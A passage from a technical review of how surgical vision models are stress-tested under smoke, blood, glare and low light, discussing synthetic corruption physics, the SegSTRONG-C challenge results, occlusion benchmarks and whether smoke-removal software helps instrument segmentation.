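Transmission through smoke is t = e^(−βd), where d is the distance light travels through the smoke and β is how strongly the smoke scatters it. If one layer of smoke halves the contrast, a layer twice as thick reduces it to a quarter.

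Anyone who knows A and t can solve the equation for J. Real smoke is harder to undo because the sensor adds noise after the smoke has weakened the signal. At t = 0.05, the difference of 0.30 shrinks to 0.015, about four of the 256 brightness levels in ordinary video, and noise can easily hide it. A plain overlay fades the clean frame's noise together with the tissue, which makes the test too easy. The tester should add fresh noise after the smoke, then compress the video. Video files store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so the tester should convert frames to actual light intensity before blending in the smoke.

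Outdoors, daylight illuminates haze fairly evenly, so a single value of A is enough. Sheng and colleagues point out that an endoscope's light weakens away from the centre of the picture, so A should vary from pixel to pixel. An overlay with one value of A makes the smoke too bright near the edges.

SurgiATM, which removes smoke from images, avoids estimating A by using the "dark channel". This is the lowest red, green or blue value in a small window around a pixel. Clear tissue usually has at least one dark colour, and smoke brightens it. In the example above, a blue value of 0.10 would rise to 0.50. SurgiATM then estimates the clean pixel as:

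J = I − D(1 − ρ)

Here D is the dark channel, and ρ is a neural network's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much light the surface reflects. If the darkest colour in the clean window is 0, this gives the same J as the smoke equation. A tester can also use the dark channel to estimate roughly how dense the smoke is in real footage when choosing t for an overlay. Grey and white instruments have a high dark channel even in clear air, so the tester has to exclude them first.

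Smoke also moves. *Rethinking Surgical Smoke* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes diffusion smoke, a plume that streams from the instrument tip, from ambient smoke, the directionless haze left after the plume hits the cavity walls. When the surgeon cauterises again, a new plume mixes with the old haze. A plume hides the area where the surgeon is working, while ambient smoke lowers contrast everywhere, so a duct can be visible through one and hidden by the other at the same average density.

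Their dataset has 120 artificial videos of 100 frames each, covering both types and a mixture of the two in 28 kinds of surgery. They took smoke-free video from three public collections and used a small network to find the instrument tip. A physics engine then released smoke from that point, varying its direction, speed and density. Each video comes with its clean original and a mask of the smoke. The blending formula is essentially the smoke equation with A set to pure white across the whole frame, so the smoke's movement is probably more realistic than its lighting.

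### Glare, blood and low light

Glare adds light until the sensor reaches its limit:

I = min(1, J + S)

S is the light that a wet or polished surface reflects into the lens, and 1 is the brightest value the sensor can record. Adding S = 0.2 to pixels of 0.30 and 0.60 gives 0.50 and 0.80, so their difference stays the same. Adding S = 0.8 would push both above 1, so both are recorded as 1 and the frame no longer shows any difference between them.

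Published tests often use cruder methods. *DepthPolyp* (2026), which presents a model for outlining growths in the bowel, adds light spots with a radius of 5 to 40 pixels and an intensity of 0.85. *Clinical Cognition Alignment for Gastrointestinal Diagnosis with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also adds spots to its test images, to imitate bubbles and reflections. Unlike real highlights, randomly placed spots don't follow wet ridges and instrument shafts or slide as the camera moves. A network trained on them can learn to ignore a shape that rarely occurs in surgery.

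Blood needs three models:

- **Opaque cover.** I = (1 − m)J + mB, where B is the colour of blood and m is 1 under the pool and 0 elsewhere. Nothing of the tissue remains where m is 1.
- **Translucent film.** I = J·f, with a separate f for each colour, because blood absorbs green and blue light more than red. Suppose a film passes 80% of red light and 20% of green. A difference of 0.30 between two tissues shrinks to 0.24 in red but to 0.06 in green. Blending in a uniform red tint would weaken all the colours equally.
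- **Splash on the lens.** The opaque formula works here if m has soft edges, because a droplet on the lens is far out of focus. The splash stays at the same place in the picture while the tissue moves behind it. Software that draws new splashes in every frame makes the test easier for a video model, which can fill the gaps from neighbouring frames.

Darkening a clean frame is a common way to simulate low light, but it leaves out the noise. Light reaches the sensor as photons, and a count of N photons varies randomly by about √N. A pixel that collects 1,600 photons has a signal 40 times as large as its noise. With a quarter of the light, it collects 400 photons and the ratio falls to 20. Raising the camera's sensitivity brightens the picture but also amplifies the noise. Multiplying a clean frame by 0.25 shrinks signal and noise together, so the ratio stays at 40.

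Wang and colleagues' suite applies darkness and noise as separate filters, but a realistic test would combine them. *SurgVisAgent* (2025) synthesises its low-light and overexposed images because real matched pairs of endoscopic images are hard to get.

### Hiding a known share of the target

A tester who pastes an instrument over an object with a known mask can calculate exactly how much of the object is hidden, which nobody knows in a real recording. Ho, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Tool*, used this method to build OccSAM-Bench from 636 colonoscopy images of polyps, growths on the bowel wall. They took instrument cut-outs from another dataset, resized and rotated them at random, and pasted them near the centre of the polyp. The software retried up to 50 times until the hidden share fell in the chosen range (up to 20%, 20–40% or 40–60%), and kept only images that met it.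 A second version removed a rectangle of the image instead, which takes away information without adding a distracting object.

The benchmark scores each output against the visible part of the polyp, the hidden part and the whole. Ho and colleagues tested seven models from the SAM family, which includes general-purpose networks that outline whatever a user marks with a box or a click, and medical versions of those networks. The table gives the DSC of three models on the smallest dataset, with pasted instruments and box prompts.

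| Model | Clean image | Whole polyp, 40–60% hidden | Visible part, 40–60% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM | 0.742 | 0.640 | 0.302 |
| MedSAM2 | 0.930 | 0.784 | 0.687 |
| SAM 3 | 0.950 | 0.618 | 0.724 |

MedSAM appears slightly better than SAM 3 when both are scored on the whole polyp. But its DSC is less than half of SAM 3's when only the visible part is scored, because much of what it marked as polyp was instrument. Ho and colleagues recommend using the visible part for the main score. That also suits the duct overlay, which should never colour an instrument, since the outline of a duct hidden behind one can only be guessed.

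At the highest severity, pasted instruments reduced performance more than blank rectangles did. The three general models averaged 0.649 with instruments and 0.799 with rectangles, while the four medical models averaged 0.520 with instruments and 0.631 with rectangles. Apparently, the tool's appearance reduced performance in addition to the effect of the missing tissue.

The pasted instruments are flat and, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, don't push tissue aside or change the lighting. The box prompts also came from the mask of the whole polyp, so they showed roughly how far the hidden part extended, information no live system would have. On the smallest dataset, which has only 60 images, the original SAM's visible score rose from 0.886 to 0.914 as the hidden share went from low to medium, so small differences there mean little.

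### Generated, staged and real footage

*Surgical Video Generation From Diffusion to World Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in the field from producing plausible frames to modelling how a surgical scene responds to actions. These models appeal to testers because they offer control over what the footage shows. *HieraSurg* (2025) generates video of gallbladder removal that can follow a supplied segmentation map, which could then serve as the true mask. *SAW* (2026), built on 12,044 laparoscopic clips, generates video of requested tool actions and proposes safety evaluation as one use. In either case, the label is correct only where the generated video follows the input, so people have to check a sample by hand. A generator trained mostly on ordinary operations will also tend to produce ordinary anatomy.

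Bleeding is a harder case because the label is a single point. Nataraj, Sogabe and Kawashima (2025, *orGAN*) began with layered silicone organs that bleed through embedded channels and take several hours each to make. They marked the bleeding point in each photograph with a black X and trained a generator on the marked images to produce new bleeding scenes that included the X. A detection program then recorded the X's position, and another network painted over it. This method can produce as many labelled bleeding images as needed, but each label is correct only if the generator put the X in the right place.

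Filming a physical set-up avoids synthetic pixels, and the robot replay in SegSTRONG-C also produced matching clean and degraded video. The weakness is that the material being filmed can be unrealistic. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) notes that developers of robotic bleeding control have mostly tested on phantoms or simple bench set-ups, which differ greatly from clinical conditions.

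Footage from real operations contains real smoke and blood, but testers have less control over them. *Benchmarking Endoscopic Surgical Image Restoration and Beyond* (Pei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes SurgClean, a dataset drawn from about 43,640 minutes of video from 414 patients. Four surgical interns picked out obscured frames and two surgeons reviewed them, which left 2,127 images with smoke, 849 with fog on the lens and 137 with splashes of blood, fat, bile or tissue fluid. A fifth of each group went into the test set, which therefore has only about 27 splash images across the four substances.

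Each image comes with the last clean frame before the disturbance. The camera and tissue may have moved in between, so the researchers estimated the motion and shifted the clean frame to match, but imperfect alignment still causes some ghosting. A duct mask transferred from the clean frame will be misaligned in the same way, which matters most for a thin duct.

For bleeding, *Synergistic Bleeding Region and Point Detection in Laparoscopic Surgical Videos* (2025) provides 5,330 frames from 95 clips, with both the bloody area and the source of the bleeding marked. The frames show real blood on real tissue but have no matching blood-free versions.

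### Severity scales

Pei and colleagues had surgeons grade smoke and fog on four levels:

| Level | Share of the view affected | Effect on the surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under a third | Anatomy visible, judgement unaffected |
| 2 | One to two thirds | Anatomy less clear, judgement unaffected |
| 3 | Over two thirds, or the operating area itself | May affect judgement |
| 4 | Over two thirds, including the operating area | Surgery has to pause |

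This is more useful than a filter setting because it describes what the surgeon can do. It still mixes area with visibility, which the grades in the duct overlay's plan keep separate. Some datasets have no grading, and *SurgVisAgent* assumes that its real smoke images are severe.

Artificial footage can be made comparable in difficulty by measuring how well people interpret it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six distortions of everyday photographs and set their strengths so that accuracy ranged from near perfect to chance. At the highest strength, either people or a standard vision model could only guess. In the main experiment, 19 people made 11,400 classifications in a laboratory.

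For the duct overlay, the tester would render smoke at perhaps eight values of t and ask surgeons to mark the duct in each frame. Grade 2 starts at the value where they begin to miss part of the duct, and grade 3 at the value where they can't locate it. If the tester repeats this for blood and low light, a given grade means the same thing in every condition.

### Checking realism

One check is to show surgeons a mix of real and artificial clips and ask which are which. With 100 clips, half of them real, a surgeon who is guessing will nearly always get between 40 and 60 right. A higher score means the artificial clips look visibly different from the real ones, and the surgeon can often say how.

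However, footage can look wrong and still be a good test. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared segmentation models' scores on street scenes in real bad weather with their scores on clean scenes with artificial weather added. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell together perfectly. Artificial snow looked unlike real snow, yet the correlation was 0.867. Averaged over all 15 artificial corruptions, it was 0.759, but it was only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night. The fog result is the most worrying for surgery because smoke overlays are based on the same haze physics. It is a reason to run the same comparison on surgical video, though the result there may differ because street fog and surgical smoke differ in many ways.

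Liang and colleagues' results allow a rough version of that check. They ran 15 methods for removing haze or smoke on their artificial videos and on real pairs of smoky and clean images from prostate operations, and scored how closely the output matched the clean image. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores works out at about 0.52, though with only 15 methods the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.8. One method came 12th on artificial smoke and third on real smoke, while another fell from sixth to 14th. A tester who compares models only on artificial smoke could easily pick one that does worse than the others on real smoke.

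Image statistics are easier to compare. The tester measures brightness, contrast, colour and dark channel in real and artificial footage and looks for differences. Sheng and colleagues went further and compared the errors that 11 smoke-removal methods made. On real smoke, the errors mostly followed a sharply peaked distribution, with many tiny errors and some large ones, and fitted a bell curve much less well. On artificial smoke, both distributions fitted almost equally well. Sheng and colleagues suggest the difference arises because real smoke is patchy and leaves large parts of the frame clear. The real and artificial smoke came from different operations, so the smoke may not be the only cause.

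Matching image statistics can't establish that generated images are realistic, as *orGAN* shows. Nataraj and colleagues compared 5,000 generated images with 5,000 photographs of silicone organs and found similar average brightness and contrast. They then trained bleeding detectors on each set and tested them on 500 frames from an operation on a pig and 500 from a human heart operation.

| Training images | Correct frames, pig | Correct frames, human |
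|---|---|---|
| Generated only | 5 of 500 | 78 of 500 |
| Silicone photographs only | 293 of 500 | 462 of 500 |
| Half and half | 429 of 500 | 499 of 500 |

In the pig video, the detector trained only on generated images marked the wrong place in 363 of the 367 frames with visible bleeding. Painting over the X may have left a faint trace at every labelled point, and the detector may have learned to look for that trace instead of the blood. The generated images were useful when mixed with other images, but they are not enough on their own to judge whether a detector works. Each video shows a single operation, so the exact percentages are weak evidence.

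### Keeping some conditions undisclosed

Developers often add artificial smoke or glare to their training footage, which is a sensible way to make a model more robust. Using the same software to make the test footage is a problem, because every generator's output has recurring flaws, such as pure white smoke, round highlights of one brightness or missing sensor noise. A network can learn to correct for those flaws and score well without performing any better on footage of real operations.

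*DepthPolyp* separates the possibilities by training models on either clean or degraded images and testing them on both. Training on degraded images raised scores on degraded test images by about 15 points for U-Net, a standard segmentation network, and about 13 for PraNet, a polyp model. The degraded set includes some real sequences with blur and reflections, but much of it is synthetic, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the filters. Measuring how much would require another test, using smoke or glare from a source not used in training.

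Liang and colleagues' results suggest the difference can be large. All the methods they compared had trained on smoke from their generator. The best method scored 33.5 decibels on new videos from the same generator and 23.8 on real pairs (higher is better). Imperfect alignment of the real pairs accounts for an unknown part of that difference.

Public test suites become less useful in the same way. Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C, long the standard set of corrupted photographs, no longer measures how models handle unfamiliar images, because training images gathered from the web already contain blur, noise and compression. Scores for nine models trained on such images had a standard deviation of about 27 points on the team's new distortions, but about 10 on older test sets, which largely no longer distinguished the models.

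Leaving one corruption out of training is a partial remedy. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) trains a monitor on five of six filter types to predict when an instrument model will fail, then tests it on the sixth. It uses 24,750 corrupted frames in all. But the six types include both Gaussian blur and motion blur, so a monitor tested on one has already trained on a similar kind of blur. For surgical smoke, a stricter split would train on simulated smoke and test on staged fog and real smoke.

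The plan for the duct overlay should therefore make the conditions and grade definitions public but withhold some of the footage and at least one generator from the developer. It should also limit the number of attempts, because the developer learns something about the hidden test from each returned score. Outsiders can't check a hidden test, so an independent body could hold the footage, run the models and publish each test set once a replacement is ready.

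## Testing instrument models under smoke, blood, glare and low light

Instruments should be the easiest target for a surgical vision model. They are rigid, mostly grey, and much the same in every patient, and people seldom disagree about where their edges are. Some of the best robustness data is also on instruments, because testers can replay a robot's movements to get matching clean and degraded footage.

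### How SegSTRONG-C made matching videos

Ding and colleagues set up two arms of Intuitive's da Vinci surgical robot over pieces of animal tissue. An operator steered the arms through a movement while a computer recorded it. The robot then replayed the movement in clean conditions, with fake blood, in fog, in dim light and over different tissue.

Another run had a plain black background, which made the reference masks easier to produce. Software picked out the arms, a general segmentation model refined the outline, and annotators corrected the failures. The masks include any part of a tool that blood covers in the bloody run, so a model that marks only the visible metal scores lower than it would if only the visible part counted.

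The dataset has 17 sequences of 30 seconds, each with 300 frames from the left camera and 300 from the right. Eleven sequences are for training and contain only clean video. Three are for validation, with clean video and swapped tissue. The last three are the test set, with 1,800 frames in each condition. The models had to mark every pixel that belonged to a tool, without naming the tools or telling them apart.

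### What each condition cost

Ding and colleagues trained four standard networks on the clean videos and tested them in every condition. The table gives the DSC of these four networks, then of two other models. One is a U-Net trained with AutoAugment, which randomly changes the colours and geometry of the training images. The other is SAM2, a video model from the SAM family.

| Model | Clean | Swapped tissue | Blood | Smoke | Low light |
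|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| SegFormer | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| SETR | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| U-Net | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| **Mean of these four** | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| U-Net with AutoAugment | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| SAM2 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.44 |

The four networks' mean DSC fell roughly a quarter in blood and smoke, and half in low light. The low-light mean is reduced by SETR, which detected almost nothing in that condition, and the other three networks average 0.57. Boundary accuracy fell more than area overlap, with mean NSD dropping from 0.78 on clean video to 0.49 in blood, 0.48 in smoke and 0.32 in low light.

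The networks labeled too many pixels as instrument in smoke and too few in blood and low light. Over the swapped tissue, they mistook bright patches for tools. An alarm that used these networks to warn when a hook nears a duct would probably give false alarms in smoke and fail to sound in the dark, which is more dangerous. DSC weights both kinds of error equally, so testers should also report false positives and false negatives separately.

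In *Performance and Non-adversarial Robustness of the Segment Anything Model 2* (Shen, Ding and colleagues, 2024), SAM2 did well in blood and smoke although it had never trained on this footage. But it started each sequence with five points marked on the tools and five off them, all taken from the true mask of the first frame. In an operation, someone would have to click on the tools through the smoke, or another model would have to find them first.

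Giving SAM2 new points in every frame lowered its DSC in smoke from 0.87 to 0.79. Shen and colleagues attribute this drop to SAM2's memory of earlier frames, which badly chosen new points can disrupt. The original SAM, which has no such memory, scored only 0.57 in smoke when it received points once per sequence.

Memory did not help in the dark, where SAM2 scored lower than three of the four standard networks. (In the challenge results, the DSC row for SAM2 appears to repeat its NSD values. The DSC figures in the table above come from the baseline results, which match those of Shen and colleagues.)

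SAM2 also scored slightly higher with the background tissue swapped than in the clean run. Changing the background alone can evidently move the DSC by a few hundredths in either direction, so small differences between conditions mean little.

### How much of the loss retraining recovers

Retraining a network on degraded footage gives an estimate of how much of its loss came from unfamiliarity. On clean video, the plain U-Net had a DSC of 0.941. In blood it scored 0.705, a loss of 0.236. When Ding and colleagues trained it on bloody footage instead, it scored 0.865 on the same test, which recovers 0.160 of the loss. The recovered share is:

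(0.865 − 0.705) / (0.941 − 0.705) = 0.160 / 0.236 ≈ 68%

This network could therefore recover about two-thirds of the performance it lost in blood. The table repeats the calculation for smoke and low light. Its last two columns give the share recovered by the U-Net with AutoAugment when trained either on the matching condition or on all conditions together.

| Condition | Plain U-Net, clean training | Plain U-Net, matching training | Share recovered | With AutoAugment, matching training | With AutoAugment, all conditions |
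|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 0.705 | 0.865 | 68% | 86% | 96% |
| Smoke | 0.660 | 0.869 | 74% | 81% | nearly 100% |
| Low light | 0.575 | 0.787 | 58% | 66% | 80% |

The share of the loss recovered by retraining can understate the effect of distribution shift, and the remainder can overstate how much information the blood or darkness destroyed. This is because a retrained network may still be partly unfamiliar with these images or fail to use all the information in them. The last column shows that a better-trained network recovered nearly all of the loss under blood and smoke, so most of the third that the plain U-Net could not recover in blood was due to the limits of that network and its training. In low light, a fifth of the loss remained even after the best training, though a stronger network might reduce that too.

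The calculation also uses the clean score as the upper limit and does not account for chance differences between training runs. When the plain U-Net was trained on all conditions together, its clean score dropped from 0.941 to 0.884, and its score in blood was lower than after training on blood alone (0.808 against 0.865). With only three test sequences, a share of 68% could easily have been 60% or 75%.

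Ding and colleagues see no clear evidence that AutoAugment reduces distribution shift, and think it helps networks extract more from a poor image. Their smoke results suggest it does both. AutoAugment raised the smoke score of the clean-trained U-Net by 0.23, but that of the smoke-trained U-Net by only 0.08. If it only helped networks read poor images, the two gains should have been closer. The gap may be partly because the smoke-trained network, already at 0.87, had less room to improve. In blood the two gains were similar (0.09 and 0.07), perhaps because AutoAugment's random colour changes can resemble haze but don't hide parts of the image as blood does.

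Collecting degraded footage for training also works, but requires a lot of video. The team added bloody, smoky or dim sequences to the clean training set one camera arrangement at a time. Even a little degraded footage helped, but scores did not approach those of a network trained only on the degraded condition until there was about half as much degraded footage as clean. Few hospitals could supply that much labelled video of heavy bleeding.

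### The ten submissions

The challenge ran from May to September 2024. Teams received only the clean training video and the validation set, but they knew that the test would involve blood, smoke and low light. Forty teams registered and ten submitted working models, which the organisers ran on the hidden test videos. For the final ranking, the organisers added up each team's places for DSC and NSD in the three conditions.

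| Rank and team | Main approach | Clean | Blood | Smoke | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. ICVS-2AI | nnU-Net, with smoke from a generative model | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 2. UBCRCL | Colour plus estimated depth; added fog, darkness and random cover | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 3. Tailor | Transformer; added blur, darkness, blood and smoke | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 4. FightTumor | U-Net with AutoAugment; added smoke and flare | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
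| 5. AIMI | Multi-scale network; general augmentation only | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 6. SK | One network cleans the image, a second segments it | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| 7. SAM_KHU | State-space network; generated artefacts | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 8. CCG_DGIST | Lightweight attention network | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 9. VSI | Older network; added smoke and darkness | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
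| 10. Medical_Mechatronics | SAM2 fine-tuned separately for each condition | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

The abstract reports a mean DSC of 0.939 for the "challenge winners". That figure combines the best team's score in each condition, so no single model achieved it. ICVS-2AI averaged 0.930 and UBCRCL 0.929, both far above the 0.792 of the U-Net with AutoAugment.

The winners succeeded mainly because they knew which conditions the test would include. Five of the stronger teams added artificial smoke to their training images and had a mean DSC of 0.94 in smoke, compared with 0.85 for AIMI and CCG_DGIST, which added none.

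The team ICVS-2AI had the best smoke score. It trained a CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert one kind of picture into another without matched pairs, on 1,496 clear and 220 smoky frames from real keyhole operations. The team used this network to add smoke to the challenge's training images and kept the original masks. Its model therefore learned indirectly from real surgical smoke, which the other teams' rule-based overlays only approximated.

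Adding even crude imitations of blood to training images was enough to improve performance when blood was present. SK drew red ellipses on its training images and UBCRCL covered random parts of them, and the two teams averaged 0.92 in blood. Ding and colleagues report an average of 0.85 for five other teams, which they say used no augmentation aimed at blood. However, one of the five, Tailor, lists added blood in its method description. Moving Tailor to the first group changes the averages to 0.91 and 0.84, so the teams that imitated blood still scored higher.

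UBCRCL also gave its network a depth map, which an existing model estimated from each frame, because a tool should still stand out in depth from the tissue behind it when colours change. UBCRCL ranked first in blood and over swapped tissue, which is consistent with depth helping. How much it helped is unknown, because the team also trained with fog, darkness and random cover, and there is no score for its network without depth.

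Models needed to perform well on clean video to perform well on degraded video, but among the better teams, clean scores did not predict much. Across all ten teams, higher clean scores went with higher scores in blood and smoke, partly because the weakest models did badly in every condition. Among the six teams with a clean DSC of at least 0.94, the correlation between clean score and score in blood was about zero. Six teams is a small sample, but a hospital that uses clean-video scores to choose between good models could well pick the wrong one.

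The size of the drop can also mislead, so a test report needs to include the score under the test condition too. In blood, VSI lost slightly less DSC than the winner, ICVS-2AI (0.053 against 0.056), but VSI fell from 0.65 to 0.60 while ICVS-2AI still scored 0.92.

### What the challenge leaves out

The robot arms moved through free space and never cut, grasped or burned anything. The fog also lacked the plume that real smoke forms at the instrument tip. Each condition appeared alone and at only one strength, so the results can't establish how much blood a model tolerates or how it performs when blood and smoke occur together.

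Smoke, blood and other visual disturbances often occur together. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* describes a tool tracker for a robot that treats spleen injuries. The tracker's mean average precision was 94% on 127 test frames. Its main failures involved the cautery hook during coagulation, when smoke, electrical arcing and pooled blood coincided and lowered its confidence. The reported position error of 4.3 pixels covers only predictions with confidence above 0.6, so it probably excludes many of the most difficult frames.

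The test set is also narrow, since all three sequences used the same arrangement of camera and robot. The organisers ran significance tests between teams on individual images, which treats neighbouring frames as separate evidence. Only three points out of 60 separated first and second place, and three new recordings could easily reverse their order.

The most serious limitation is that the teams knew the test conditions in advance. The winners showed that a team can prepare a model for blood, smoke and darkness without real examples from the test setting. Nobody tested their models on an unannounced condition, so it is unknown whether the models would work with a fogged lens or a splash of bile.

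### Evidence from real operations

The earlier competition on bowel surgery, ROBUST-MIS 2019, took its images from routine operations, with whatever blood and smoke occurred in them. Its organisers first looked for causes of failure by inspecting the worst results. In *Beyond rankings*, Roß, Bruno and colleagues (2023) replaced that inspection with a statistical analysis.

An engineer made 51,542 annotations on 2,728 test images from ten operations, recording which visual problems affected the background and each instrument. The team then fitted a regression to the results of five competing models. The regression estimated how each problem changed the odds that a model labelled a pixel correctly, with the other problems held fixed, and accounted for the similarity between images from the same patient.

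An overlapping instrument did the most harm, more than halving the odds that a pixel marked as one instrument belonged to that instrument. Underexposure, motion and material covering the instrument also lowered accuracy. Blood on an instrument and smoke in front of one had no significant effect, but smoke in the background caused a small loss of accuracy.

The result for blood seems to contradict SegSTRONG-C, where blood lowered the standard networks' DSC by a quarter. The difference is probably due to training data, since the bowel-surgery models trained on footage of real operations with plenty of blood, while the SegSTRONG-C networks trained on footage with none. The amount of blood may also differ, since the engineer recorded only whether it was present. A robustness score therefore depends on the model's training footage, and the 25% drop can't be generalized to all instrument models.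 Low light reduced performance in both studies, so the evidence of harm is strongest for low light among the four conditions.

Roß and colleagues also asked five experts to judge what had caused the failures in 100 poorly segmented images. The experts' answers differed widely from each other and from the regression results, so a tester who picks stress conditions by looking at a few bad frames may well pick the wrong ones.

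The team then built a model to address the weaknesses it had found, adding a map of likely instrument pixels and motion information from earlier frames. The model beat the four best competition entries in most of the difficult categories. Motion information raised the basic network's median score from 0.44 to 0.91, but added almost nothing once the network also had the instrument map. The full method took more than two seconds per image, which is far too slow for live use.

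### Glare

There is very little measured evidence on glare. SegSTRONG-C has no glare condition, and the main result from real operations comes from Roß and colleagues, who found no harm. Reflections in the background had no significant effect. Reflections on an instrument were associated with better results on one of the four measures, with the odds of a correct pixel 25% to 50% higher.

That doesn't prove glare helps. A shaft that reflects the lamp is usually close to the camera and well lit, which makes it easier to find anyway, and the regression did not account for distance. Nearly every frame of bowel surgery also contains reflections, so there were few without them for comparison. The annotations did not distinguish a small highlight from a white patch that covers half the tool.

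Highlights could plausibly help segmentation. *Towards Object Segmentation Mask Selection Using Specular Reflections* (2025) relies on the fact that a reflection must lie on an object's surface. Its method chooses the largest candidate region that contains the highlight, which improved IoU by up to 26.7% over SAM2. The images were not surgical, though, and in the abdomen both wet tissue and steel instruments shine.

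Other work treats glare as a problem but doesn't measure how much it affects instrument models. *UnReflectAnything* (2025) describes highlights as a serious obstacle to estimating depth in robotic surgery. In *SurgRIPE challenge* (2025), a competition on estimating the position and angle of instruments, a team from Imperial College London added a step to remove glare. The team also trained on images with random holes, so its overall score doesn't isolate the effect of glare.

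A robot replay could fill this gap. The robot would repeat the same movement while the tester filmed it once with a polarising filter that suppresses reflections and once without. The tester would then correct for the light the filter absorbs and grade each frame by how much of the tool's outline lies in saturated pixels. Although *UnReflectAnything* notes that polarisation cameras, which can separate reflections from the underlying surface, are impractical in most surgical systems, this matters much less on a test bench.

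### Cleaning the image first

A developer can also remove the smoke from an image and pass the cleaned image to an unchanged model. The team SK tried a version of this in SegSTRONG-C. It scored a respectable 0.91 on smoke, but the top four teams scored higher, and all of them had trained on artificial smoke without a cleaning step. In low light, SK scored only 0.54.

Intuitive has run the most direct test. In *Seeing Through Smoke*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) placed pig organs in a sealed chamber, filled it with fog and then sucked it out, keeping the camera fixed. This gave 5,817 pairs of smoky and clear images, covering many smoke densities. They trained a smoke-removal network on about 80,000 artificial pairs and compared it with eight older methods on 2,720 of the real pairs. They then ran two models on the cleaned images, SAM3 to find instruments and FoundationStereo to estimate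 depth from the left and right images.

| Cleaning step | Instrument IoU | Mean depth error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.15% | 47.22 mm |
| New method, artificial smoke only | 81.48% | 49.42 mm |
| New method, further trained on real pairs | 81.81% | 47.64 mm |
| Best of the eight older methods | 81.31% | 48.02 mm |
| Worst of the eight older methods | 74.98% | 59.44 mm |

The best smoke-removal method improved instrument IoU by 0.66 points, but six of the eight older methods lowered it. Every method gave worse depth estimates than leaving the smoke in. Lu and colleagues suggest that FoundationStereo, the depth model, already handles smoke, and that removing it may introduce differences between the left and right images that the model has to match.

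The reference masks are SAM3's own output on the clear images, so perfect cleaning would bring the score to nearly 100%. Smoke lowered the score by about 19 points, and the best cleaning method recovered less than one of them. The test therefore measures agreement with SAM3's output on clear images, including any mistakes in it.

Results for artificial smoke are much better. In *LapaFM*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on more than 20,000 minutes of surgical video and derived a smoke-removal network from it. They added artificial smoke to standard test sets and then removed it.

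- **Instruments.** DSC returned to 0.935 and 0.941 on two datasets, against 0.948 and 0.957 on the original clear images.
- **Finding polyps.** The area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, returned to 0.995, against 0.999.
- **Classifying polyps.** Smoke lowered accuracy significantly, and cleaning restored only part of it.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the last result to leftover artefacts and the loss of fine detail. This makes sense because an instrument has a large, regular outline that a network can reconstruct from fragments, while identifying a polyp's type can depend on its fine surface pattern. The cleaning network was trained on artificial smoke, so if the test smoke came from the same generator, the instrument results would overstate performance on real smoke.

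Sheng and colleagues ran MedSAM on real smoky frames cleaned by ten smoke-removal methods, each with and without their SurgiATM module. Adding the module raised the instrument DSC every time, by between 0.0003 and 0.034. But they give no score for the uncleaned frames, only example images in which cleaning improved the masks, so the scores don't show whether cleaning helped. Lu and colleagues found that smoke removal can fail to improve on results from uncleaned frames.

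### Invented and erased detail

Smoke-removal software calculates its output from the smoky image, so it can't add information about what is behind the smoke. It can only make the image look more like the clear images the instrument model was trained on. That helps with distribution shift, but training the instrument model directly on smoky images could also help.

Dense smoke leaves little but noise in the image. A network trained to produce clear pictures can either smooth the noise away, which may erase a thin wire or the edge of an instrument jaw, or fill the area with whatever usually appears in similar places. Lu and colleagues point out that wisps of smoke can also resemble tissue texture. With glare, any replacement for a saturated pixel is a guess based on its surroundings.

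Milder faults are common too. Sheng and colleagues show colour shifts and grid patterns in the output of existing methods. SurgiATM reduces these but sometimes damages the area around dark pixels, because it assumes that dark regions contain little smoke.

Average image scores are a poor way to catch such faults, because a few wrong pixels along the edge of a tool hardly affect the average over a whole image. In Intuitive's test, one older method produced images much closer to the clear originals than another (19.7 against 16.4 decibels), yet instrument IoU was two points lower on its images.

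Surgeons notice some problems that don't show up in technical scores. For *AI-based smoke removal in robotic urooncologic surgery*, Buck, Janßen and colleagues (2026) showed 20 urology clinicians ten clips with real smoke, each next to a cleaned version. The software had done well in technical tests of stability, but 20% of the clinicians found the cleaned video less stable than the original and 35% saw disturbing artefacts. Half disagreed that the cleaned video looked clearer. When the clinicians compared anatomical detail directly, 75% saw no difference and 25% saw a slight improvement.

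The study was small and not blinded, and the clinicians knew that their own institution had developed the software, which if anything should have biased them in its favour. Buck and colleagues showed them no smoke-free reference, so the clinicians could see a striped border or a flicker but could not have noticed a convincing piece of tissue that wasn't really there.

Finding invented and erased detail takes tests in which the tester knows what is behind the smoke:

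1. **Run the model three times.** Score it on the clear, smoky and cleaned versions of the same frame. Cleaning is worthwhile only if the third score beats the second, and the tester should also compare it with a model retrained on smoky images.
2. **Hide the target completely.** Add smoke so dense that nothing of the instrument remains, then clean the frame. Any instrument that appears in the output is invented.
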